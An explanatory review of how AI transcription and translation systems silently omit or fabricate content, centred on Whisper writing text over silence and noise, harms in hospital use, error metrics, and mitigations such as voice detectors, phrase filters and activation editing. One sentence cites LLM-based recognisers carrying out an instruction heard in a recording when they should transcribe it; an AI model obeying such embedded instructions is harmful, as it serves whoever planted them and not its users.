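# Silent failures in AI translation and transcription: omission, fabrication and verification

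## How machines transcribe and translate, and what makes an error silent

Machine transcription turns speech, or an image of a page, into text, and machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. In both, the output should have the same content as the source (the audio, the page or the original text). Most current systems are generative models, which produce their output one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how well it follows from the source and the output so far. The result is usually good and nearly always fluent. But these models can also skip a sentence, or add one that was never in the source, and the output then reads as smoothly as a correct one.

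### Encoder and decoder

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts, as described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The encoder converts 30 seconds of sound at a time into a long series of numbers that represent what is audible at each moment. The decoder writes the transcript in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, based on the encoded audio and the tokens already written. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a marker that ends the transcript. An encoder-decoder translation system works the same way, but its input is a sentence instead of sound.

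Radford and colleagues describe the decoder in OpenAI's *Whisper* as "an audio-conditional language model". A language model predicts what text comes next. After training on millions of sentences, a decoder rates some continuations as much more likely than others, whatever the source contains. This learned bias is called the language prior. If a cough covers one word of a familiar phrase, the prior can supply it, but the prior can also cause errors. Early versions of Whisper tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many training transcripts included speakers' names. Some further training on transcripts without names corrected this. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI hypothesizes more generally that the model produces text nobody spoke because it combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

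### When errors looked like errors

Statistical translation systems, the generation before neural ones, tracked which source words they had already translated. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes how they did this with a coverage vector, which holds a 1 for each translated source word and a 0 for the rest. Plain neural decoders keep no such record, so they can skip a word or translate it twice.

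Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained statistical and neural translation systems on narrow collections of text and tested them on unfamiliar material. One test sentence was the German for "Look around you". A statistical system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around." A neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." The first is visibly wrong, but the second is good English with no connection to the source. Another German sentence described police surrounding a man, using a verb that was new to both systems. The statistical system left the verb in German. The neural system wrote that the police "stabbed him", and Koehn and Knowles say that here it "fails silently".

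They also estimated that, of 64,379 source words, the neural system dropped 3,769 (5.9%) and the statistical one 2,274 (3.5%), although the two had identical scores on the usual measure of overlap with a human translation. These are old systems, and today's translate far better. But Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar contrast on unfamiliar text, where statistical output was mostly adequate but not fluent, and neural output was mostly fluent but not adequate.

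Speech recognition went through a similar change. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers on about 43,000 English utterances. The oldest design maps sound straight to letters with no language model. When they blanked out 30% of the audio, most of the words this design added were phonetic garble. Whisper's errors can be much harder to spot. Its largest version transcribed an Indian-accented speaker's "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

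A larger language model does not always make a recogniser add more words that were never spoken. The newest recognisers in that comparison use a full large language model as their decoder. One of them, Qwen3-ASR, added 1,353 words in the blanked-audio test, while the smallest Whisper added 51,797, mostly by repeating phrases in loops. Two others with language-model decoders added 7,689 and 10,187. Those two compress the audio heavily before the decoder receives it, and Ginjala and colleagues conclude that encoder design matters more than language model size.

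### Translation by prompt

A general language model needs no special machinery to translate. The user writes an instruction such as "Translate this label from German into English" and pastes the source after it. The model receives both as a single input and continues the text, token by token, with what should be the translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the report on the field's main contest, is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". More elaborate systems prompt the model repeatedly. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a translation, refines it through further prompts into a pool of candidates, and then compares the candidates in pairs to vote for the best.

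Prompting a language model to translate introduces other errors. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) widens the definition of hallucination to cover refusals, irrelevant text and output in the wrong language, most of which a reader can see. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, report a subtler error from commercial work. The English source contained the phrase "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named the country, North Korea. Speech recognisers built on language models have similar faults. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists "catastrophic deletion" and carrying out an instruction heard in the recording instead of transcribing it.

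### Omission, fabrication and silent failure

Take an invented medicine label in German that means: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not drink alcohol."

An omission is content in the source that is missing from the output. The English label ends after the sentence about food.

A fabrication is content in the output that the source doesn't support. For example, the English label translates both sentences of the original and adds "Keep in the refrigerator."

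A silent failure is an omission or fabrication that a reader can't detect without the source, because the output shows no sign of it and the system gives no warning. Suppose a system translates a German medicine label into perfect English but leaves out the sentence that says not to drink alcohol. A patient who reads no German can't tell that anything is missing. If the label had said "Do not Alkohol trinken", the patient would have known to ask.

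Many papers call fabrication "hallucination". According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to translations unrelated to their source, and research on summaries later extended it to any statement the source does not support, even a true one. The refrigerator sentence is therefore a fabrication even if its advice is sound. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) separate the cause of an error from its result. When a recogniser's output no longer follows the audio, the result may be a fluent falsehood, but it may also be garble, repetition or nothing at all. When they disabled parts of two recognisers, none of the 354 outputs they had judged was a fluent invention. They argue that a loss of connection to the source is necessary for fluent fabrication but not sufficient.

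Whether an error stays silent also depends on the reader. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 museum visitors in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, some deliberately faulty. Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meaning. Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither problem, even though native English speakers had picked out the clumsy sentences in an earlier check.

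### How a fabrication can win

Suppose a recogniser receives a silent clip and can output only "Thank you" or an empty transcript, and that its language prior favours "Thank you" by 5 to 1 because transcripts usually contain words. The final odds are the prior odds multiplied by how well "Thank you" fits the audio relative to the empty transcript.

If the audio barely influences the decoder, both candidates fit about equally well, so the multiplier is close to 1 and "Thank you" wins by about 5 to 1. If silence fits the audio 1,000 times better, the empty transcript wins by 1,000 to 5, or 200 to 1. The prior favors "Thank you" by 5 to 1 in both cases, so the empty transcript wins only if silence fits the audio more than five times better.

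The sum is only an illustration of weak conditioning, in which the source has too little influence on the output. A real decoder gives one probability for each next token, with expectation and evidence already combined. But this kind of error does occur in practice. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations* (2025) documents Whisper writing text when the recording contains no speech.

Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured how much each transcribed word depends on its own audio. They replaced the audio of a single word with silence and compared the probability the recogniser gave the correct word before and after. Across six recognisers, 33–49% of correctly transcribed words depended only weakly on their own audio, meaning the word was at most twice as probable with the original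 recording as with the edited one. When the recognisers transcribed the edited recordings, the fifth of words that depended least on their audio still appeared 76–83% of the time, while the fifth that depended most appeared about 1% of the time.

All of those words were correct in the unedited transcript, and Sailor and colleagues caution that a low score does not mean a word came from linguistic context alone. But a recogniser that can use context to fill a gap can fill it wrongly when the context is misleading. Translation models can also invent content when they hardly know the source language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, a 2026 evaluation of language models, found that many translations of medical conversations from Dinka and Kanuri into English were entirely invented.

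### How an omission can win

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token output has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, and a twenty-token output has 0.9²⁰, about 0.12. If the ten-token output is the first half of the twenty-token one, the truncated version has almost three times the probability of the full one.

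Stopping also has a probability, which acts as a counterweight. A well-trained decoder should give the end marker a very low probability halfway through a sentence. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains that a model that gives the end marker too high a probability may ignore the rest of the input and produce a truncated translation. In the extreme case, a model can score an empty translation highest. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) examines why this happens even though training should prevent it.

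The common remedy is to divide the score by the length, so that the software compares averages per token. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) reports that this makes outputs roughly the right length but doesn't fix the underlying model. In the example, both outputs average 0.9. The average is calculated only from the words in the output, so you can't tell from it that ten are missing.

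Confidence scores also fail to flag omissions, because a word that a recogniser never wrote has no score. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) therefore had to leave out 7,489 missing words when they tested, in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, whether nine recognisers' scores could identify transcription errors. *RED-ACE* (2022), which describes a tool for highlighting transcription errors, excludes words dropped from an otherwise correct passage because "there is nothing to highlight". On clean speech, those were only 0.37% of words. In the experiments of *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), selecting for very high confidence even brought in transcripts with progressively more deletions.

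### Counting errors

The standard measure of transcription errors is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Suppose someone says "You should not take this tablet if you are pregnant" and the recogniser drops "not". One error in ten words gives a word error rate of 10%, and the advice now means the opposite. Dropping "this" would give the same error rate without changing the meaning of the advice.

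The total error rate also doesn't show which kinds of error a system makes. On Indian-accented English, Ginjala and colleagues measured similar word error rates for the smallest and largest Whisper models they tested, 17.6% and 19.0%, but added words made up 18% of the small model's errors and 51% of the large one's. A recogniser can also have a low error rate without relying heavily on the audio. Among the six systems that Sailor and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest average word error rate had the second-highest share of words that depended only weakly on their sound.

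Calculating word error rate requires a correct transcript, which users seldom have. They can instead use a check that flags suspicious items, and three numbers describe how good it is. Precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong items that get flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that get flagged. When Kuhn and colleagues flagged words with low confidence, precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64, depending on the recogniser. Roughly half the flags were mistaken and roughly half the errors went unflagged, even with the best threshold for each transcript.

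A low false alarm rate can mislead when errors are rare. If 10 words in 10,000 are wrong, a check with a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1.33% would find 7 of the errors but also flag about 133 correct words, so its precision would be 5%. Sayed and colleagues also found low precision in practice. They flagged transcripts that diverged sharply from the correct wording, usually because the two had no run of four words in common, and asked a language model to judge which were fluent inventions. It confirmed 1 of 185 flags for one recogniser and 8 of 116 for the other. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in short utterances.

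Recall should also be measured separately for each kind of error. A check that scores only the words in the output might catch most fabrications but would miss every cleanly dropped sentence.

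## Whisper writes sentences over silence

Whisper transcribes clear speech well, but it also writes text when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) reported the first large outside test of this fault. In spring 2023 they ran Whisper on 13,140 interview clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive. The clips averaged about ten seconds, and each had a human transcript. In 5,335 of them the speaker had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The rest came from a control group without speech impairments.

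To find invented text, Koenecke and colleagues ran the clips through Whisper twice, once in April and again in early May. They picked out clips where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continued with combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added a step with egg wash. The researchers confirmed by hand that Whisper had made up whole phrases or sentences in 187 clips (1.4%). The true number is probably higher, because this method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

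Over the two runs, those 187 clips produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of them as harmful. Some described violence, some contained made-up names or illnesses, and some imitated a video host or pointed to a website. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". Another retold Cinderella, and Whisper ended the transcript with "Thank you for watching!"

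Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Long pauses are a likely reason for the difference. Koenecke and colleagues used a voice activity detector, a separate program that identifies speech in audio, and it detected no voice in 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia, against 15% for the control group. Within each group, though, the clips with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group). A regression that also controlled for age, education and other traits still linked inventions to longer pauses and longer utterances.

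In December 2023, after an update from OpenAI, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the same clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But they had selected these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison can't show how often the other services fail on other audio.

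### Whisper in hospitals

Hospitals were already using Whisper. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported for the Associated Press that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. The tool is an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". It told the reporters that it continually studies how to reduce fabrications and uses feedback when updating its models.

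Nabla said it knew about the problem and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But its tool erased the original recording, for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare the transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that you can't catch errors without the original recording.

Burke and Schellmann also heard that a University of Michigan researcher had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. This is compatible with the 1.4% rate for ten-second clips, because meetings are far longer. If each clip independently has a 1.4% chance of containing an invention, a 20-minute recording has about an 80% chance of containing at least one.

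### Tests on audio without speech

Whisper is still the most popular open speech recogniser, though no longer the most accurate. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper large-v3, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival, NVIDIA's Parakeet. NVIDIA's Canary has a lower average word error rate on the 25 languages it covers, 8.1% against Whisper's 9.9%. But Whisper covers 99 languages, and its licence allows commercial use, unlike that of SeamlessM4T, another strong rival. Developers in places like Malaysia also choose Whisper because it copes fairly well with speakers who switch languages mid-sentence.

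Zolkepli tested Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The large-v3 model wrote words for 61.9% of the 42 clips of room tone (the faint background noise of a quiet room), 97.0% of the 600 music clips and 89.9% of the 1,168 clips of other sounds. The music may include some singing, so the clips of other sounds are a better test.

These percentages count only transcripts that contain words. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the rate is 100% for all three kinds of audio and all three OpenAI models in the test. For large-v3 on room tone, that raises the failure rate from 62% to 100%. The words-only rate matters more to someone reading the transcript, because a stray full stop won't mislead them.

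Whisper also has a built-in filter, and differences in how researchers apply it probably explain much of the gap between two failure rates reported for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 city noises. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) reported 76% in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reported 96% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded a transcript whenever Whisper gave a high probability that the clip contained no speech. Aparin and colleagues discarded it only if Whisper's confidence in the words was also low, which lets more invented text through.

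### What Whisper writes, and why

Whisper often invents the same few phrases. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the large-v3 model on 301,317 recordings of noises and silence, and it wrote letters or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs. Less common outputs included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from online video subtitles.

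These phrases seem to come from Whisper's training data, internet transcripts that nobody had fully checked by hand. Aparin and colleagues explain that silence or music could therefore be paired with unrelated text, and that the model learned to associate the two.

The length of a noise seems to matter more than which noise it is. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 noises, and Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The same noise often produced different words at different lengths.

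The decoder's language prior is a likely cause, since the decoder has to choose the end marker immediately to leave a transcript empty. But the encoder contributes too. Aparin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the encoder's output alone, whether Whisper would write text for a noise. Given one noise that produced text and one that didn't, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly nearly 80% of the time, so the encoded audio already differs between the two kinds of clip before decoding begins.

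Sayed and colleagues tested two NVIDIA recognisers and found another sign that the encoder matters. An encoder is a stack of processing blocks, and they bypassed one block at a time. Skipping a middle block raised the share of transcripts that diverged sharply from the correct wording by at most 8.5 percentage points. Skipping the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points in one recogniser and 42 to 88 in the other. Neither recogniser is Whisper, and skipping blocks made them produce garble and repetition, so this doesn't explain where "thanks for watching" comes from. It does suggest that the end of the encoder is one place where a transcript can lose its connection to the audio.

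### Runaway repetition

Whisper can also get stuck in a loop and write the same word or phrase many times. Zolkepli tested this with 1,440 clips in which a sound or phrase repeated a known number of times, and compared that number with the repeats in the transcript. At the 95th percentile, large-v3 wrote exactly the right number. Turbo, a faster version with 4 decoder layers instead of 32, wrote 18 times too many.

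Readers can usually spot a loop, so it is less likely than an invented sentence to be a silent failure. But loops can distort a system's overall score. A version of turbo that the developer Mesolitica had tuned on Malay had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech. When Zolkepli left out the roughly 1% of clips with loops, the rate fell to 33.9%.

### Passing the fault to other models

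Developers often transcribe large amounts of audio with Whisper, then train a new recogniser on the transcripts. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper were built this way. So were Canary and one version of Parakeet, which NVIDIA trained on Granary, a collection of machine-made transcripts. Before training, developers filter out transcripts that look wrong, including ones with invented text.

Zolkepli argues that this filtering cleans the data but does not fix the fault. If Whisper writes "thank you for watching" over music, the filter deletes the clip, so the new model never gets an example of music paired with an empty transcript. It learns from Whisper's good transcripts of speech but gets almost no training on how to handle audio without speech.

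Speech datasets hide the problem further, because their makers usually cut recordings down to the parts where someone is talking. Zolkepli searched for loops and for words written where a detector found no speech. These failures appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, whose makers had cut podcasts and YouTube videos down to speech.

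The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these successors on silence. NVIDIA added non-speech audio to Canary's training data to reduce invented text, so Canary may do this less than Whisper.

### Filtering the audio or the transcript

The simplest remedy is to remove silence and noise beforehand with a voice activity detector, which passes Whisper only the stretches it classifies as speech. Barański and colleagues tested two detectors on short recordings of speech with unrelated noises added before or after it. Without a detector, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%, which can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error. The Silero detector reduced the rate to 8.0%, while WebRTC, an older detector, reduced it only to 68.3%.

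A detector used to prevent fabrication may cause omissions by mistaking quiet speech for noise, because Whisper then never receives those words. In a test by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, Whisper with a detector lost no utterances from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. But audiobook readers speak clearly, so the result is little evidence that a detector would keep the words of a patient with a weak voice.

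Whisper's built-in filter misses much of the text that Whisper invents. According to Aparin and colleagues, Whisper often gives invented text high confidence and a low probability of "no speech", so the text passes both of the filter's tests. A stricter setting helps some versions more than others. For the medium-sized Whisper, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. This cut the rate of invented text on noise from 29.5% to 13.1%, but raised the share of real utterances that Whisper discarded from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 still left the rate of invented text at 46%. Some software for running Whisper, including the widely used vLLM, doesn't offer these settings.

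Another approach is to delete stock phrases from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues listed phrases that Whisper had fabricated more than four times and that are rare in ordinary English. They left out "thank you", which made up a quarter of all the fabrications they had collected, because people say it so often. Deleting the listed phrases and removing loops lowered the word error rate in their test from 104.8% to 17.1%. Adding Silero lowered the rate further, to 6.5%.

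Their invention rate for the phrase list was 0.0%, but this means little because they counted only loops and listed phrases as inventions, and the method deletes exactly those. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made a shorter list from one set of noises and counted any remaining text as an invention. With that list, large-v3's rate on city noises fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

A longer list catches more fabrications, but it also matches more transcripts of real speech. Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On clips where a detector had found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched one of them. On clips with speech, about a fifth of outputs also matched. A phrase list is therefore much safer to use after a detector has found no speech.

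### Training on silence

Developers can also train the recogniser on noise and music paired with empty transcripts. Mesolitica did this when it tuned two versions of Whisper for Malay. The table shows how often each model wrote words on audio without speech, and how often it correctly transcribed short phrases that were actually spoken. For the second test, Zolkepli used synthetic voices speaking stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" in 83 languages.

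| Model | Words on room tone | Words on music | Words on other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian-v2 (tuned from large-v2) | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malaysian-turbo-v3 (tuned from turbo) | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

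Malaysian-turbo-v3 was by far the least likely model to write text for audio without speech. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, against 68.0% for turbo, the model Mesolitica started from, and 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58.0% of the clips of repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that the model had become less likely to write anything at all, not better at telling speech from noise.

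Training on silence may not be the only cause of the missing phrases. Tuning on Malay had badly damaged the model's performance in other languages. On the typical language in a separate 58-language test, it made more character errors than there were characters in the correct transcript. The phrase test covers 83 languages, so some of the phrases are probably missing because of that damage.

Zolkepli's own experiments, on 33 pairs of models tuned from large-v3, separate the two better. Both models in each pair trained on some ordinary speech and on silence, music and noise with empty transcripts. One also trained on 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking Whisper's stock phrases, transcribed correctly.

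Without the spoken phrases, every model recovered at most 60.2% of them, fewer than the original large-v3 did. The model that least often wrote words for a set of real recordings without speech did so on 7.1% of them, but it recovered only 29.2% of spoken phrases, and its word error rate on English audiobooks tripled.

Adding the spoken phrases raised recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs. In 31 pairs, it also reduced the share of speechless recordings for which the models wrote words. This makes sense, because a model that has to write "thank you for watching" in some transcripts and leave it out of others can't rely on the phrase alone and has to use the audio.

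In the model Zolkepli rates best, the share of room-tone clips that produced words fell from 61.9% (26 of 42) to 2.4% (one). On the real recordings without speech, the share fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. The 99.9% is high because Zolkepli collected these recordings by searching for ones on which Whisper failed. The share of spoken phrases the model recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%.

The improvement came with higher error rates on other tests. The word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. All of Zolkepli's tuned models did worse than the original on that multilingual test. The recovery figures may also be too favourable, because the spoken phrases in the test came from the same kinds of synthetic voice as those in training. Adding these phrases to the training data also cut the share of clips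 with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, so part of the benefit may come from the lower share of silent examples.

### Editing Whisper's internal signals

Two groups have edited Whisper's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, to try to change its behaviour without retraining it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala recorded the decoder's activations for noises that made Whisper write text and for noises that didn't. They found the main directions in which the two sets of activations differed, and removed those directions during transcription. This raises the probability Whisper assigns to a clip containing no speech, so the built-in filter catches more invented text.

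Applying the method to every clip cut large-v3's average invention rate on three collections of noise from 47% to 0.85%, but it also made Whisper discard more than 10% of the audiobook utterances. A gentler version makes the edit only when Whisper already gives at least a 5% probability of no speech. With this version, the invention rate was 4.1%, and Whisper discarded 2.9% of the clearer audiobook utterances and 1.4% of the harder ones.

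A voice activity detector did better overall in the same comparison. Its invention rate was slightly higher, at 5.2%, but it discarded no utterances. Its word error rate on the clearer audiobooks was 2.7% instead of 6.2%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest software could flag uncertain passages for a person or another system to check, instead of deleting them. A reader would then know something might be missing.

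Aparin and colleagues edited the encoder's activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Changing ten of those features at two layers cut large-v3's invention rate on a mixed set of noises from 86.9% to 27.3%. On the clearer English audiobooks, the word error rate rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. The increase was far larger for Chinese, where the character error rate on one test rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because the sparse autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech.

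### Newer models on two silent clips

Some newer general-purpose models can detect that a clip contains no speech, though the evidence is thin. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MECAT*, asked 17 audio models to describe the speech in two silent clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech in either clip. The more recent Gemini 3 models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro described "a dramatic monologue" in one clip, and Gemini 3 Flash invented speech in both, including a man counting in Spanish.

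Two clips are too few to show how often any of these models fails. A model that invented speech on half of all silent clips would still pass both a quarter of the time. The task also differed from transcription, because asking a model to describe the speech implies that there is some.

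## Finding invented words in transcripts of real speech

Most tests of fabrication in speech recognition use noise or artificially damaged speech. Invented words are harder to find in transcripts of unaltered speech, because most of each transcript is right. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) presents the first collection of such transcripts in which people marked the fabrications.

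The recordings come from Earnings-22, a collection of 119 hours of English-language earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The speakers come from 27 countries, and the recordings are split into 57,390 short clips. Barański and colleagues transcribed every clip with each of seven speech recognisers: Whisper large-v2, large-v3 and turbo, CrisperWhisper (a retrained large-v2), and NVIDIA's Canary, Canary Flash and Parakeet.

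### Choosing the hardest clips

To find clips likely to contain fabrications, they measured how much the recognisers disagreed. For each clip, they took every pair of transcripts, treated one as correct, calculated the word error rate of the other, and averaged the results. They then picked from the clips with the highest averages, reasoning that audio is probably difficult if seven good recognisers produce very different transcripts of it.

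Ten paid annotators listened to these clips and marked any words that didn't correspond to the sounds in the recording. Transcribing "profit" as "prophet" is a mishearing, whereas adding "thank you" when nobody said it is a fabrication. Two annotators worked on each clip and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Annotators marked only words that appeared in a transcript, so HALAS has no labels for omissions.

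The final set has 3,611 clips. CrisperWhisper fabricated text in 21.4% of them, large-v3 in 23.8% and large-v2 in 43.8%. Barański and colleagues deliberately chose clips on which recognisers struggle, so they warn that these rates don't represent everyday use.

Annotators found fabrications in 858 of large-v3's transcripts, so its rate for the whole collection is at least 1.5%, even if it invented nothing in the other 53,779 clips. Zolkepli found failures in 0.39% of 8,000 clips from Earnings-22, but counted only loops and words written where a detector found no speech. That method misses invented phrases added to real sentences.

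Everyday fabrication rates also vary widely with the type of recording. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested recognisers on random samples instead of difficult clips. They estimated that large-v3 fabricated text in 0.3% of clips from audiobooks, 4.5% from medical conversations and 10.1% from meetings. A language model judged the transcripts, and the same model wrongly flagged many transcripts when Barański and colleagues tested it on HALAS, so the higher estimates may be overstated.

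### What the recognisers invented

A low word error rate did not rule out fabrication. Some transcripts with invented words had error rates as low as 6.25%, or one error for every sixteen words spoken. The error rates of transcripts with and without fabrications overlapped heavily, except where the invented text was very long.

Many of the fabrications were stock phrases, as they are when Whisper transcribes silence. On average, a recogniser's ten most common fabrications made up 55% of its total, and its thirty most common made up 75%. The top ten made up 34% for Canary Flash and 83% for Parakeet. Common examples were "you", "thank you", "okay" and "yes". A filter can't simply delete these, because people also say them.

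Barański and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's language model, to rate how much each fabrication changed the meaning. It rated more than a quarter of the fabrications from Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and large-v3 as severe, and more than 38% of those from large-v2 and the two Canary models. Since ten phrases make up 83% of Parakeet's fabrications, some of its severe ones must be among those ten. Even an invented "yes" could change the meaning severely if it answered a question that the speaker had left open. GPT-4o mini gave consistent ratings when asked five times, but that doesn't show that a person would agree with them.

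### Checking one recogniser against another

One way to look for fabrications is to run a second recogniser and compare the transcripts. A long-established method called ROVER aligns several transcripts and takes a vote on each word. *MOVER* (2025), which extends ROVER to meetings, explains that ROVER relies on the systems having different error patterns. *Sommelier* (2026), a system for preparing speech data, uses such a vote to reduce fabrications, accepting a word if at least two of three recognisers output it. If no two agree, it uses Whisper's version, so a word that only Whisper invented can still get through.

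In HALAS, all seven recognisers invented thirteen phrases in common, including "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". This overlap is a reason to doubt that recognisers' errors differ enough for voting to remove them. If two recognisers invent "thank you" at the same point, the phrase will survive a vote.

Barański and colleagues compared how often each recogniser invented each phrase across the whole dataset, but did not test whether two recognisers invented the same phrase in the same clip. Their selection method also favoured clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so a clip in which all seven added the same words to an otherwise correct transcript would have ranked low and probably been left out. HALAS therefore can't show how often agreement between recognisers hides a fabrication.

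Different recognisers may fail on the same clips, because the same audio may be difficult for all of them and because some were trained on transcripts that Whisper produced. If two recognisers each invented text in 1% of clips and their errors were independent, both would invent text in only 1 clip in 10,000. Shared causes would raise that rate. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared eleven recognisers on the same dictation audio and found that some errors, such as those on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, occurred in every system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of text-only language models also often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

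*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) found evidence both for and against relying on agreement between recognisers. It used a popular test set of European Parliament speeches whose official transcripts contain many mistakes. For example, they often omit a spoken "thank you" before "Mr President". The six recognisers with the lowest word error rates on this test reproduced 18–30% of the mistakes, even though the audio contradicted them. The others reproduced at most 10%. Several recognisers can therefore agree on an omission because they have all adapted to the same test.

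Lebryk and colleagues used a panel of four recognisers to find mistakes in official transcripts. They counted a passage as a mistake when all four recognisers made the same correction, and 93% of these corrections also appeared in transcripts that people had checked. Unanimous corrections were usually right, at least when the panel left out the recognisers that most often copied the official mistakes.

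Disagreement between two recognisers is too common to be a good warning of invented words on its own. When Sayed and colleagues compared two NVIDIA recognisers, the transcripts differed on 67% of clean recordings and up to 95% of degraded ones. Most of these differences can't have been fluent inventions, because those were rare in both systems. A reviewer who checked every difference would have to listen to most of the audio.

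### Measuring the text

Other checks give each transcript a score and flag those above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, and recall is the share of bad transcripts that get flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A check with a precision of 90% and a recall of 10% has an F1 of 18%.

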